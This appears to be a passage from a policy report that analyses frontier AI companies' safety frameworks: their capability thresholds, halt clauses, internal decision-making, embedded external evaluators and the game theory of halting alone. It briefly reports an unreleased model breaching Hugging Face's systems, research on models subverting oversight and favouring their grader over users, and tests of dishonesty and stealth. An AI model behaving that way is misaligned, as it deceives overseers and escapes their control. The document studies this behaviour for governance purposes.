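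Anthropic took several attempts to define this threshold. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, which readers could take to mean either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of the people working on it. Version 3.1 specified the pace of AI progress. Version 3.4 addressed the case where AI tools greatly speed up research but other obstacles slow it down by as much. If progress would have fallen to half its usual rate without AI tools, and the tools restore it to normal, they have doubled the pace. Anthropic does not count this as meeting the threshold, because nothing suggests a runaway acceleration. It concedes that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize".

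The words "or expect" soon affected how Anthropic applied the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not met it. The two statements are compatible, but they show that meeting the threshold depends partly on a forecast about the company as well as on findings about a model.

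### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and G42

Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. To set one, it identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then the smallest set of capabilities the model would need to do so. The September 2025 revision (Google DeepMind, 2025) narrowed these levels to the threats that warrant the strictest measures. In that version, a model reached the first CBRN level if it gave attackers with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

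"Expected harm" is harm weighted by its likelihood, so this definition is closer than most to the approach Koessler and her co-authors recommend, in which a company derives capability thresholds from an estimate of risk. But DeepMind doesn't attach a figure to "severe", so nobody can tell how much expected harm is too much.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) adds a lower tier of tracked capability levels for significant risks that may appear before a model reaches a critical level. So far, the tracked levels cover CBRN weapons and the combined field of AI research and misalignment. Version 3.0 had a separate set of critical levels for misalignment. The new version has a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, roughly a model's ability to evade oversight and to understand its own circumstances.

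DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds" below the critical levels to give warning if a model might reach a critical level before its next full assessment. These are much like the safety margin that Raman and colleagues recommend. DeepMind can move an alert threshold if progress speeds up, or if it finds that a model which set off the alert is still far from the critical level and poses an acceptable risk.

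Microsoft grades each capability as low, medium, high or critical. Its CBRN grades depend on whom the model helps and with what. A model is medium if it gives an expert some help with a known threat. It is high if it gives meaningful help with a novel threat to an expert, or with a known threat to someone with a general scientific education. It is critical if it gives an expert meaningful help with a highly dangerous novel threat, or makes it significantly easier for a low-skilled person to develop and use a known one. Microsoft has said it prefers such qualitative descriptions because they leave flexibility while understanding of AI risk is still developing.

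Amazon has a single tier, the Critical Capability Threshold, for capabilities in its three risk areas that could pose severe risks to public safety. G42 covers only two areas, biology and cybersecurity. A model reaches G42's biological threshold if it enables someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a weapon, or if it helps design new weapons with far greater potential for damage.

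All these companies worry about an amateur with a biological weapon, but they use the same words for different degrees of danger. A model that makes it much easier for someone with little skill to produce and use a known pathogen is critical on Microsoft's scale. OpenAI would rate it High at most, because Critical requires either a new threat or a fully automated laboratory process. Knowing that neither company has released a "critical" biological model would therefore be little help in comparing them.

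### Meta's outcome test

Meta starts by listing outcomes that it considers catastrophic. It then describes threat scenarios that could produce each one and assesses how much a model would help someone carry them out. Meta rates the risk as critical if the model would "uniquely enable" at least one scenario. Below that level, the risk is high or moderate, depending on how much the model would help.

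Meta's scenarios are more concrete than most companies' thresholds, and a tester can build an exercise around any of them. For chemical and biological weapons, Meta lists three outcomes. The first is the spread of known medium-impact weapons to people of low or moderate skill. In one scenario leading to it, a small cell becomes able to carry out complex laboratory procedures consistently. The second is the spread of high-impact biological weapons, comparable to known agents, to highly skilled groups. The third is the creation of new high-impact biological weapons.

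The problem with Meta's threshold is the word "uniquely". If a rival's model offers the same help, Meta's model does not uniquely enable anything, however dangerous it is. Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar problem with marginal risk, but here it is part of the threshold's definition. Two companies could release equally dangerous models in the same week, and each could cite the other's model to argue that its own was not unique. Meta could reasonably argue that withholding a model protects nobody if attackers can download an equivalent. That argument is weaker when the rival's model is available only through a service that monitors its users.

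Other companies also compare their models with a baseline, but they fix it in the past. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021, and for novel weapons Anthropic uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. In 2025, Google DeepMind's CBRN baseline was a world without generative AI. New releases by competitors do not change these baselines. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly inspired its criteria for choosing risks, but its fixed baseline year avoids the weakness in Meta's test.

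### Numbers at xAI and Magic

In its August 2025 framework, xAI set two numerical limits. For malicious use, a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with a biological weapon. For loss of control, it should be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise appears to believe.

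These are limits on behaviour and not on capability, since a model with expert knowledge of pathogens passes the first test if it refuses often enough. In that respect xAI's approach fits the halt clause better than a capability threshold does, because the company measures the model with its safeguards in place. It has a different weakness, which is that a refusal rate is not a level of risk. A determined attacker will ask more than once. If each of 20 differently worded requests had an independent 1 in 20 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

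$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

The 64% figure shows how little protection the limit guarantees against someone who keeps trying. It is not an estimate of danger, because real attempts are not independent and one answer is rarely enough to build a weapon. The result also depends on which questions the test includes, and an easy set would make any model look safe.

The honesty limit is lax, since a model could lie in 49% of the test's cases and still meet it. It is also unclear how dishonesty on a benchmark relates to the chance that people lose control of a system, though a model that readily lies under pressure would be harder to oversee. METR quotes xAI as saying it "may utilize" its thresholds and procedures, which leaves some doubt about how firmly the company means to apply them.

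Magic, a small developer of coding models, used a numerical threshold to decide when to test for dangerous abilities. Its 2024 policy requires it to have a full set of these tests ready once a model passes 50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems. The reasoning is that a model this good at general coding might also have dangerous abilities. The benchmark is objective and takes less work to run than the full tests. But its maintainers keep adding new problems, so 50% does not mark a constant level of skill.

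Magic based its trigger on four capability levels, which it described as illustrative. A model reaches the biological level if its expert-level guidance would let a non-expert synthesise a viable pandemic agent, or let an expert create a new biological threat. Magic promised to develop detailed tests, with advice from experts, before deploying frontier coding models.

### Signatories without a threshold for severe risk

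METR found no capability thresholds in the frameworks published by Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA. Cohere's concerns are mostly those of a company that sells AI to businesses. It lists malware and child sexual exploitation under malicious use, and illegal discrimination and insecure code under harmful outputs. These harms are real, but they are not the kind of severe risk ministers described in Seoul.

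NVIDIA and Naver both name severe risks, but neither defines a capability at which such a risk would become intolerable. NVIDIA lists cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, and large-scale persuasion and discrimination. It assigns a model to a risk category according to the model's capabilities, its intended use and how independently it operates. Naver lists loss of control and misuse, with biochemical weapons as an example.

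METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of what the signatories have published, lists IBM and Samsung separately. IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices but included no framework for severe risks. Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its own devices. Models small enough to run on a phone are unlikely to be at the frontier, so Samsung could argue that no threshold would apply to its models, but the commitments do not excuse a signatory from publishing a framework on that ground.

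Six signatories had published no thresholds by December 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Some of them may no longer have been building models that the pledge would cover. Inflection had lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft two months before the Seoul summit, and 01.AI turned from training large models to building business products on DeepSeek's models. Zhipu and MiniMax both went on developing large models, so this would not explain why they published no thresholds.

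In 2025, Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories whose models pose systemic risks to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. It was also the only one of the six companies to sign the Paris Declaration of November 2026. Neither step fulfills its promise in Seoul to publish its thresholds and explain how it chose them.

### Measured against paragraph II

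Under paragraph II, companies should explain their thresholds, illustrate them with examples, make it possible to assess whether a model has crossed one, and take outside advice.

The larger developers explain their thresholds best. OpenAI lists its five criteria, Google DeepMind describes how it works back from harms to capabilities, and Anthropic keeps a changelog with reasons for most revisions. They explain why a capability is dangerous much more clearly than why the limit shouldn't be slightly higher or lower.

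Several companies also illustrate their thresholds with examples. Meta uses scenarios, and OpenAI describes the harm that could follow from crossing each threshold, such as millions of deaths from a new pathogen for which society has few defences. Microsoft's graded scale shows what falls just short of the critical level as well as what reaches it.

Most of the thresholds are hard to measure consistently. Under the standard in Britain's 2023 paper, several people with the same information should agree on whether a model has reached a threshold. That is hard to achieve with the definitions of OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, which all depend on words like "meaningful", "significantly" and "substantially". METR notes that in early 2025 OpenAI described its deep research model, without safeguards, as on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Yet in the randomised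 trial covered by Parry, Williams and colleagues, models from the middle of that year made no significant difference to what novices achieved in a laboratory. The two findings concern different tasks and models, but a company that relied on expert judgement of a model's answers could still reach a different conclusion from one that relied on laboratory results, and both could defend their conclusions.

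Anthropic's thresholds have become less measurable over time. Its first policy called for tests specified in advance and a sixfold safety buffer in the computing power used for training. Anthropic dropped both in October 2024, arguing that fixed tests can miss new dangers or be too cautious and that the science could not support a precise buffer. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had models at the current one. By February 2026 it had acknowledged that showing a model had not crossed its lower threshold for AI research required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Its current policy does not describe in detail beforehand the tests that would determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

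Some of the shift towards judgement is defensible. A fixed test is useless if a model can pass it by memorising the answers, and xAI's honesty limit shows that a precise threshold can still be undemanding. But each step towards judgement also made it harder for outsiders to notice that a model had crossed a threshold.

Outside advice is the least documented part of how the companies set their thresholds. OpenAI says it incorporates feedback "where appropriate" from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government and its partners. Google DeepMind may involve governments and other outside actors where it sees fit. Magic promised to consult experts about its tests. These descriptions are so loose that it is hard to tell whether outside advice ever changed a threshold. The governments' own attempt to propose common thresholds had failed.

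### The grades of December 2025

The most detailed assessment of the frameworks is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the research non-profit SaferAI. It grades the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, following an approach that co-author Siméon Campos and others had proposed earlier that year. It gives each company a score on each criterion, 780 scores in all, with supporting quotations, reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

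Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere scored lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. These scores are for the frameworks before Anthropic's rewrite and Google DeepMind's version 3.1.

Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. Stelling and colleagues look for a tolerance that combines the severity of a harm with its probability. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it gives no probability at which that harm becomes unacceptable. A company can set capability thresholds without explicitly deciding on that probability. The researchers object that the company then decides it implicitly, through the safeguards it considers good enough, and that outsiders have no fixed standard they can use to notice if the company becomes more lenient.

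Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice of any of its peers on every criterion, so companies could improve a great deal by copying one another. They would gain least in risk analysis and evaluation, the part of the study that covers thresholds, where the combined best practice scored only 39%, compared with 75% for governance. One explanation the researchers offer is that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while the methods for analysing AI risk are still under development.

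The study also found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has identified yet. A new kind of danger may therefore have no threshold. Some revisions had also made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. Stelling and colleagues point out that without a log of changes and reasons, an outsider cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from retreat.

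The percentages should be read with some caution because Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment was present on paper, not how good it was or whether the company kept it. A company would score well for an elaborate framework that it ignored, and badly if its procedures were careful but unpublished. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement and that low marks may be natural in such a young field. These limitations matter less for thresholds, because paragraph II asks companies to set out and explain them, and outsiders can do little to check compliance with the halt clause if a company keeps its real limit private.

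Anthropic rewrote its policy two months after the study, moving further from what the graders wanted. It argued that detailed lists of future controls had proved too rigid, and that developers should instead have to make a convincing case for safety. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. It would prefer that third parties govern all frontier developers and decide which arguments are adequate.

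## When each company's framework says to stop, and who decides

The halt clause covers both development and deployment, but in December 2025 only six of the twelve published frameworks had conditions for halting both. METR counted nine with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had both. Naver, Amazon and xAI had them only for deployment, Magic and NVIDIA only for development, and Cohere had neither. METR therefore found some kind of stopping rule at eleven of the twenty signatories.

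The count fell in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the pause commitment that METR had counted. That leaves eight frameworks with a deployment rule, seven with a development rule and five with both. Magic arguably belongs on the deployment list too, because its policy required safeguards before wide release of any model that set off its tests for dangerous capabilities. The totals combine very different rules, ranging from firm promises to half a sentence in NVIDIA's framework.

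### Microsoft, Meta and G42

Microsoft's rule, from February 2025, is the closest to the Seoul wording. If the company identifies a risk it "cannot sufficiently mitigate", it will pause development and deployment until mitigation practices improve enough to address the risk. Microsoft partly defines "sufficiently" by requiring safeguards to keep a model's risk at medium on its four-level scale, so a model still rated high or critical after mitigation should not be released.

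A promise to pause development means little if the company tests only finished models. Microsoft commits to screening its models during the first stage of training, at the end of that stage, before deployment, and then at least every six months. This is firmer than the Seoul text's "as appropriate".

Meta will not release a model that reaches its high threshold unless it can reduce the risk to moderate. It will stop developing a model that reaches its critical threshold if it cannot mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context". That phrase allows Meta to continue development by changing its release plan, which the Seoul text also permits. For example, a model too dangerous to publish as open weights might be acceptable on Meta's own servers.

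Meta's procedure can also allow development to resume after a pause. When a model appears to uniquely enable a threat scenario, Meta pauses development and investigates whether any barrier remains between the scenario and the catastrophe. If it finds one, it adds new scenarios to its framework and reassesses the model. For example, if tests showed that a model would let a small, unskilled group carry out complex laboratory work reliably, Meta might conclude that the group still could not obtain the pathogen. Meta could then write a scenario that includes obtaining it, rate the model high instead of critical, and resume development.

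This step makes sense because a scenario that leaves out a real obstacle overstates the danger. But Meta would be revising the test after seeing which model had failed it, and the result would determine whether a paused project could resume. It would therefore have more reason to look for overlooked obstacles than for overlooked shortcuts. If Meta finds no such obstacle, development stays on hold until the company has identified adequate mitigations.

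G42's rule depends on which safeguard is missing. It must restrict the model's deployment if it cannot reach the necessary level of protection against misuse, and pause "further capabilities development" if it cannot reach the necessary level of security. The logic is the same as in METR's 2023 proposal.

G42 promises less than the halt clause on two points. Restricting deployment could mean offering the model to fewer customers, while the Seoul text rules out deployment entirely. G42 can also keep training a model it cannot make safe to use, as long as the weights are secure. However, its reference to capabilities development resolves an ambiguity in the Seoul text by leaving engineers free to work on safety during a pause.

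G42 may also never apply its rule. It presumes that a model is below the threshold if the model does worse on relevant public benchmarks than another organisation's model that evaluators have found to be definitely below the threshold. This spares a smaller developer a lot of testing, but it also makes G42's decision depend on how well someone else tested a different model.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

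OpenAI's framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model rated High to customers until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it may continue developing the model under suitable security. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI will halt further development until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

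Taken alone, that wording would let OpenAI end a halt by specifying safeguards in a document without building them. Another part of the framework closes most of this gap by requiring Critical models to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development. Together, the two provisions require OpenAI to work out the standard and then meet it.

In April 2025, OpenAI listed several pages of example safeguards for models rated High but, as AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out, had not yet specified how it would respond to models rated Critical. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. Instead, it rated Astra Critical while still rewriting the document, most of which dated back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

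Google DeepMind describes when it may continue developing or deploying a model. Under version 3.0 of its framework, which it replaced in April 2026, a model that had reached a critical capability level posed an acceptable risk for further development or deployment if it met certain conditions. The framework only implied a duty to stop, and it introduced its list of conditions with "for example", so other grounds for continuing might also have been enough.

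Some of the listed conditions concerned the risk itself, such as whether mitigations had reduced it to an acceptable level, but others did not. Security could count as adequate if it matched what developers applied to other models with similar capabilities or risk profiles, so a low standard across the industry could justify a low standard at Google DeepMind. The company could also accept weaker security if it judged that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweighed the risks. The halt clause allows neither argument once the residual risk is above the threshold. A company may weigh benefits when it sets its threshold, but Google DeepMind could weigh them again when deciding whether to proceed.

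The Seoul text is unclear about internal use, but both companies' frameworks address it. OpenAI requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capabilities. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework required approval before models that had reached its capability levels for AI research could be released or deployed internally on a large scale.

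### Companies that promised half

Amazon tests a model again after adding safeguards. If the model still crosses a critical threshold and the safeguards cannot adequately control the risk, Amazon will not deploy it until better ones are in place. This rule is clear, and it is stricter than one that relies on a forecast that safeguards will be ready in time. But Amazon does not make the same promise about development, even though automated AI research is one of the three risks it covers. A model could speed up AI research inside the company without being deployed to customers.

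The rules at xAI and Naver also restrict only deployment. xAI's limits on answering restricted queries and on dishonesty are criteria for deploying a system, so the company should not release a model that exceeds them but may continue training it. Naver says it should deploy AI systems only if safeguards "have proven effective". That standard is demanding on paper, but Naver has no capability threshold to determine which systems need the safeguards.

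Magic's rule covers a case that the others mostly overlook, in which a company doesn't know how dangerous its model is. If a model passes Magic's benchmark score before the company has adequate tests for dangerous capabilities, Magic will halt development until the tests are ready. The halt clause alone would not require this. Magic is vaguer about what it will do if a risk passes a "red-line". Its measures include delaying or pausing development "in the worst case".

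METR counted NVIDIA's mention of "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" as a condition for halting, although the phrase doesn't specify when a pause would be necessary.

### From test result to verdict at OpenAI

All these rules depend on someone deciding that a model has crossed a threshold and that its safeguards are inadequate. OpenAI describes this process in the most detail.

OpenAI begins with automated tests. It runs them on a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available supporting software, to approximate what a determined attacker could get the model to do. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have the capability being tested. OpenAI treats the results of even a thorough test as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because people may later find ways to get more out of the same model.

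Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for a deeper investigation, which may include laboratory studies or outside testers. The scores alone don't decide the outcome, because the group also considers matters such as how sound the tests were. In August 2026, for instance, OpenAI combined test results with expert assessments before concluding in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra.

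If a model has crossed a threshold, the group receives a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists how severe harm could occur, the safeguard against each possibility, the evidence that the safeguards work, and an estimate of the residual risk. The group may then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend better ones or a different form of deployment. The group tries to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The listed options do not include recommending that the model be abandoned, so a halt would result from the group continuing to withhold its approval.

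Even then, the group only advises. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. OpenAI's leadership can also decide without the group's participation, and the framework specifically denies the group the power to "filibuster". The leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and appoints its chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed.

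The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the leadership's decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision "where necessary". This is the strongest check in the framework, but it operates after the decision, because the procedure does not require the board to approve a release in advance. A reversal could still stop further training, or withdraw a released model if OpenAI had not published its weights.

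The process also depends on the staff who gather the evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

OpenAI has since added a much faster procedure for emergencies during training, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). If automated monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm, and if they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity. Under the ordinary procedure, by contrast, the leadership can accept a doubtful risk and proceed. The emergency rule covers only a particular piece of work, such as a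 training run, and does not determine whether OpenAI should continue developing the model.

### Who decides at other companies

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework gave the decision to "the appropriate governance function". Before an external release, that body had to find the safety case adequate for every critical capability level the model had reached, so its role was more than advisory. It also reviewed any important later change to the safety case. But the passage doesn't identify the body's members or show whether they were independent of the people who wanted to release the model.

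Microsoft's 2025 framework leaves the final decision to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or their delegates. At Meta, a leadership team can approve a release, ask for more testing or require further mitigations. All four companies therefore keep the decision with their own management or internal bodies.

Stelling and colleagues reviewed twelve frameworks and found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and that it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors.

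### Why it matters who judges

A company that halts loses sales, investment and time, while a catastrophe would mostly harm other people. This difference can affect the decision even if everyone involved is honest about the evidence.

Let p be the probability that a model causes a catastrophe, H the total harm, C the cost of halting and s the share of the harm that would fall on the company. A company that considered only its own losses would halt if

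$$p > \frac{C}{sH}$$

Someone who counted everyone's losses would halt if the probability of a catastrophe were greater than the cost of halting divided by the damage the catastrophe would do. A company that counted only its own losses would divide by the most it could lose instead. Suppose the catastrophe would do $500 billion in damage, halting would cost $5 billion, and the company could lose at most $50 billion before going bankrupt. The company should halt if the probability is above 1% when everyone's losses are counted, but it would continue until the probability reached 10% if it counted only its own.

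This model is crude because it leaves out that executives also care about their reputations and other people's lives, and that a halt can deprive users of something valuable, which would raise C for society as well. OpenAI did pause some training in August 2026 despite what it called "great cost and delays". So a company that judges itself can stop, but it still has an incentive to stop later than an outsider would.

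In principle, a threshold fixed in advance removes this bias, because the company no longer has to weigh costs when a model is ready. But the bias can return when the company interprets the threshold's wording. Microsoft decides what it can "sufficiently" mitigate, OpenAI decides what "sufficiently" minimises a risk, and Google DeepMind decides what level is "acceptable". When the evidence is unclear, the company also chooses whose interpretation to accept. Stelling and colleagues note that other dangerous industries use independent oversight partly to keep commercial pressure from overriding safety, and they expect the lack of such oversight to matter more as AI capabilities and competition increase.

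### The case for deciding in house

Developers have practical reasons for making this decision themselves. Their staff know how they trained a model, can test unfinished versions and can see how it behaves in daily use. They can also act faster than an outside committee, which could not investigate an alert in the 30 minutes that OpenAI allows its teams. Involving more people also creates more opportunities to steal the model's weights, which is one of the dangers the safeguards are meant to prevent.

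Another argument is that outside expertise is limited. OpenAI says it will use third-party testers when its own assessment suggests a model needs them and suitable testing is available. It cautions that outside specialists in fields such as biology may not be experts in AI, so their opinions are only one part of the evidence. OpenAI has given outsiders early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged external tests of risks including deception, cyberattacks and planning of laboratory work. It describes this work as a supplement to its own evaluations.

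These are good reasons for company staff to run the tests and handle emergencies, but weaker reasons for the company to make the final decision on a release, which rarely has to be made within minutes. Outsiders could make or confirm that decision using evidence the company gathered, provided they had enough access to check it.

### Outside review

Until recently, outsiders often saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Apollo, which tests models for covert attempts to subvert their developers, cites an unreleased OpenAI model that breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether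 it monitors every use of a model, and testing the model alone reveals little about those.

Apollo's remedy is to embed outside evaluators in the company with the same access as employees. In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies endorsed the idea. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged "employee level" access on 12 September, after Anthropic made a similar pledge.

Six days later, more than 100 researchers and practitioners set out terms in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have full editorial control over their findings and to work for organisations that no AI company owns or governs. Evaluators should also have no other significant business with the companies and accept no payment that depends on what they find. The letter asks companies to bring in several organisations and let them disclose where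 they disagree with one another or with company staff. That would help when evidence is unclear, because the public could see that a decision was close.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations for a pilot: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether training rewards models for subverting oversight, whether tests can elicit this behaviour, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower six-week review of how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception,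 manipulation and similar behaviour.

The access falls short of Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than "employee level" access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary decision to invite them, but thought the company seemed to be retreating from Altman's promise. He hoped the pilot would be a step towards the full commitment.

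Some evidence suggests that this kind of work finds things a company would want to know. Apollo's earlier research with OpenAI showed that, as reinforcement learning proceeds, models can increasingly favour what their grader prefers over what users or OpenAI's leadership ask for. The pilots are too new to show whether such findings would stop a model. Apollo warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on development decisions. Under version 2 of OpenAI's framework, an outside finding could change the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, but the chief executive could still reject that recommendation.

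## Whether the pledge binds companies together or one by one

The Seoul commitments bind each company separately. A signatory sets its own thresholds under paragraph II and judges its own models under paragraph IV. The law firm Freshfields reads the pledge the same way, describing the thresholds as the points at which each company would consider a risk intolerable.

If one signatory halts, the other nineteen don't have to halt, reassess their own models or respond. No organisation has the authority to rule that a signatory has broken the pledge. In AGORA's copy of the text, "breach" refers only to a model crossing a threshold, not to a company breaking the pledge.

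Outsiders therefore depend largely on companies to report their own lapses. In October 2024, for instance, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own safety policy. It disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and that some of its tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. Anthropic itself judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

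Some of the Seoul promises do involve cooperation. Companies agree to work toward sharing information and to contribute to best practice and international standards. However, the plan for shared thresholds belonged to governments.

The companies made separate promises, and the halt clause makes no exception for a company whose competitors carry on. On a plain reading, a signatory must therefore halt even if no other company does. In 2026, Anthropic concluded that it could no longer make that kind of promise on its own.

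### The cost of halting alone

A hypothetical example shows why a company might hesitate to halt. Two companies are each training a model that is above its risk threshold, and neither has safeguards that would bring the risk down. If both halt, each earns $10 billion from its older models. If both continue, each earns $20 billion. If only one continues, it takes all the customers and earns $40 billion, while the other earns nothing.

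A catastrophe would cost each company $100 billion. The chance of one is zero if both halt, but 20% if either continues, which gives each company an expected loss of $20 billion. The table shows each company's earnings minus its expected loss, in billions of dollars.

| | B halts | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A halts | A: 10, B: 10 | A: −20, B: 20 |
| A continues | A: 20, B: −20 | A: 0, B: 0 |

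Company A does better by continuing, whatever company B does. It gets $20 billion instead of $10 billion if B halts, and breaks even instead of losing $20 billion if B continues. B faces the same choice, so both continue and break even, although each would have had $10 billion if both had halted. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If A halts while B continues, A gives up $20 billion and the chance of a catastrophe stays at 20%.

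That result assumes, among other things, that a single dangerous model is as bad as two. This is plausible for deliberate misuse, because an attacker whom one company turns away can go to another. It is less plausible for accidents, because each misaligned model adds its own danger. OpenAI could have prevented its model's breach of Hugging Face by halting work on that model beforehand, whatever its rivals were doing.

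Suppose instead that each model has its own independent 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If both companies continue, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

$$1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$$

By halting alone, A cuts the danger to 20%. A is still $4 billion worse off than if it had continued (−20 instead of −16), but it has removed almost half of the danger to everyone else.

The example also assumes that both companies think a catastrophe is equally likely. If B thinks the chance of a catastrophe is only 2%, it expects 18 from a race and 10 from a joint halt. B would then turn down a joint halt even if it were certain that A would halt.

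Nor do real companies face this decision only once, because they decide again with each new model. Suppose A and B agree to halt every time, and that if either cheats, both continue from then on. Cheating earns 20 once and 0 ever after, while keeping the agreement earns 10 each time. If w is the weight a company gives to the next round compared with this one, it does at least as well by keeping the agreement when

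$$\frac{10}{1-w} \geq 20, \quad \text{that is, when } w \geq \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A joint halt could therefore last without a regulator if both companies cared about the next round at least half as much as the current one. But a company that expects its next model to decide the race would give later rounds very little weight. Each company would also need a way to tell whether the other had stopped, which is difficult when training takes place in private data centres.

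Finally, A's halt changes nobody's mind in the example, but a real pause by a leading company might alarm governments into acting. GovAI thinks a pause by Anthropic could have done this.

### Competitor clauses

METR anticipated this problem in 2023 and suggested an exception for it. Some companies then wrote clauses about competitors into their own frameworks, although the Seoul text has none.

OpenAI's clause, in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, covers the case where another developer produces a model rated High or Critical without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires for that kind of capability, on four conditions:

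- It has rigorously confirmed that the other developer has done this.
- It judges that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The second condition is weaker than it looks. Suppose a rival's safeguards stop half of all dangerous requests and OpenAI's stop 99%. OpenAI could argue that lowering its rate to 60% would barely raise the overall risk, because attackers can already use the rival's model. If several companies had the same clause, the least careful developer's safeguards would determine how far the others could lower theirs.

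The clause could also weaken OpenAI's promise to halt. It applies to models rated Critical, so OpenAI can lower the standard its safeguards must meet before development resumes.

OpenAI can take rivals into account without using the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. The four conditions don't apply to that judgement, although OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments.

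Anthropic's exception was much narrower at first. According to GovAI, the company's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The example was a "clearly bad actor" scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, when AI would help with the defence.

Anthropic widened this exception in the second version of its policy, in October 2024. It might now lower its safeguards if any other developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The exception no longer required a malicious developer or an imminent catastrophe. If it did lower its safeguards, Anthropic would have to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the danger. Unlike OpenAI, it could act on a forecast of a rival's next steps.

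Other frameworks have provisions with a similar effect but don't call them exceptions. Under Meta's framework, a model may not count as "uniquely" enabling a catastrophe if a rival's model is equally dangerous. Under version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind could treat its security as adequate if that security matched what other developers applied to comparable models.

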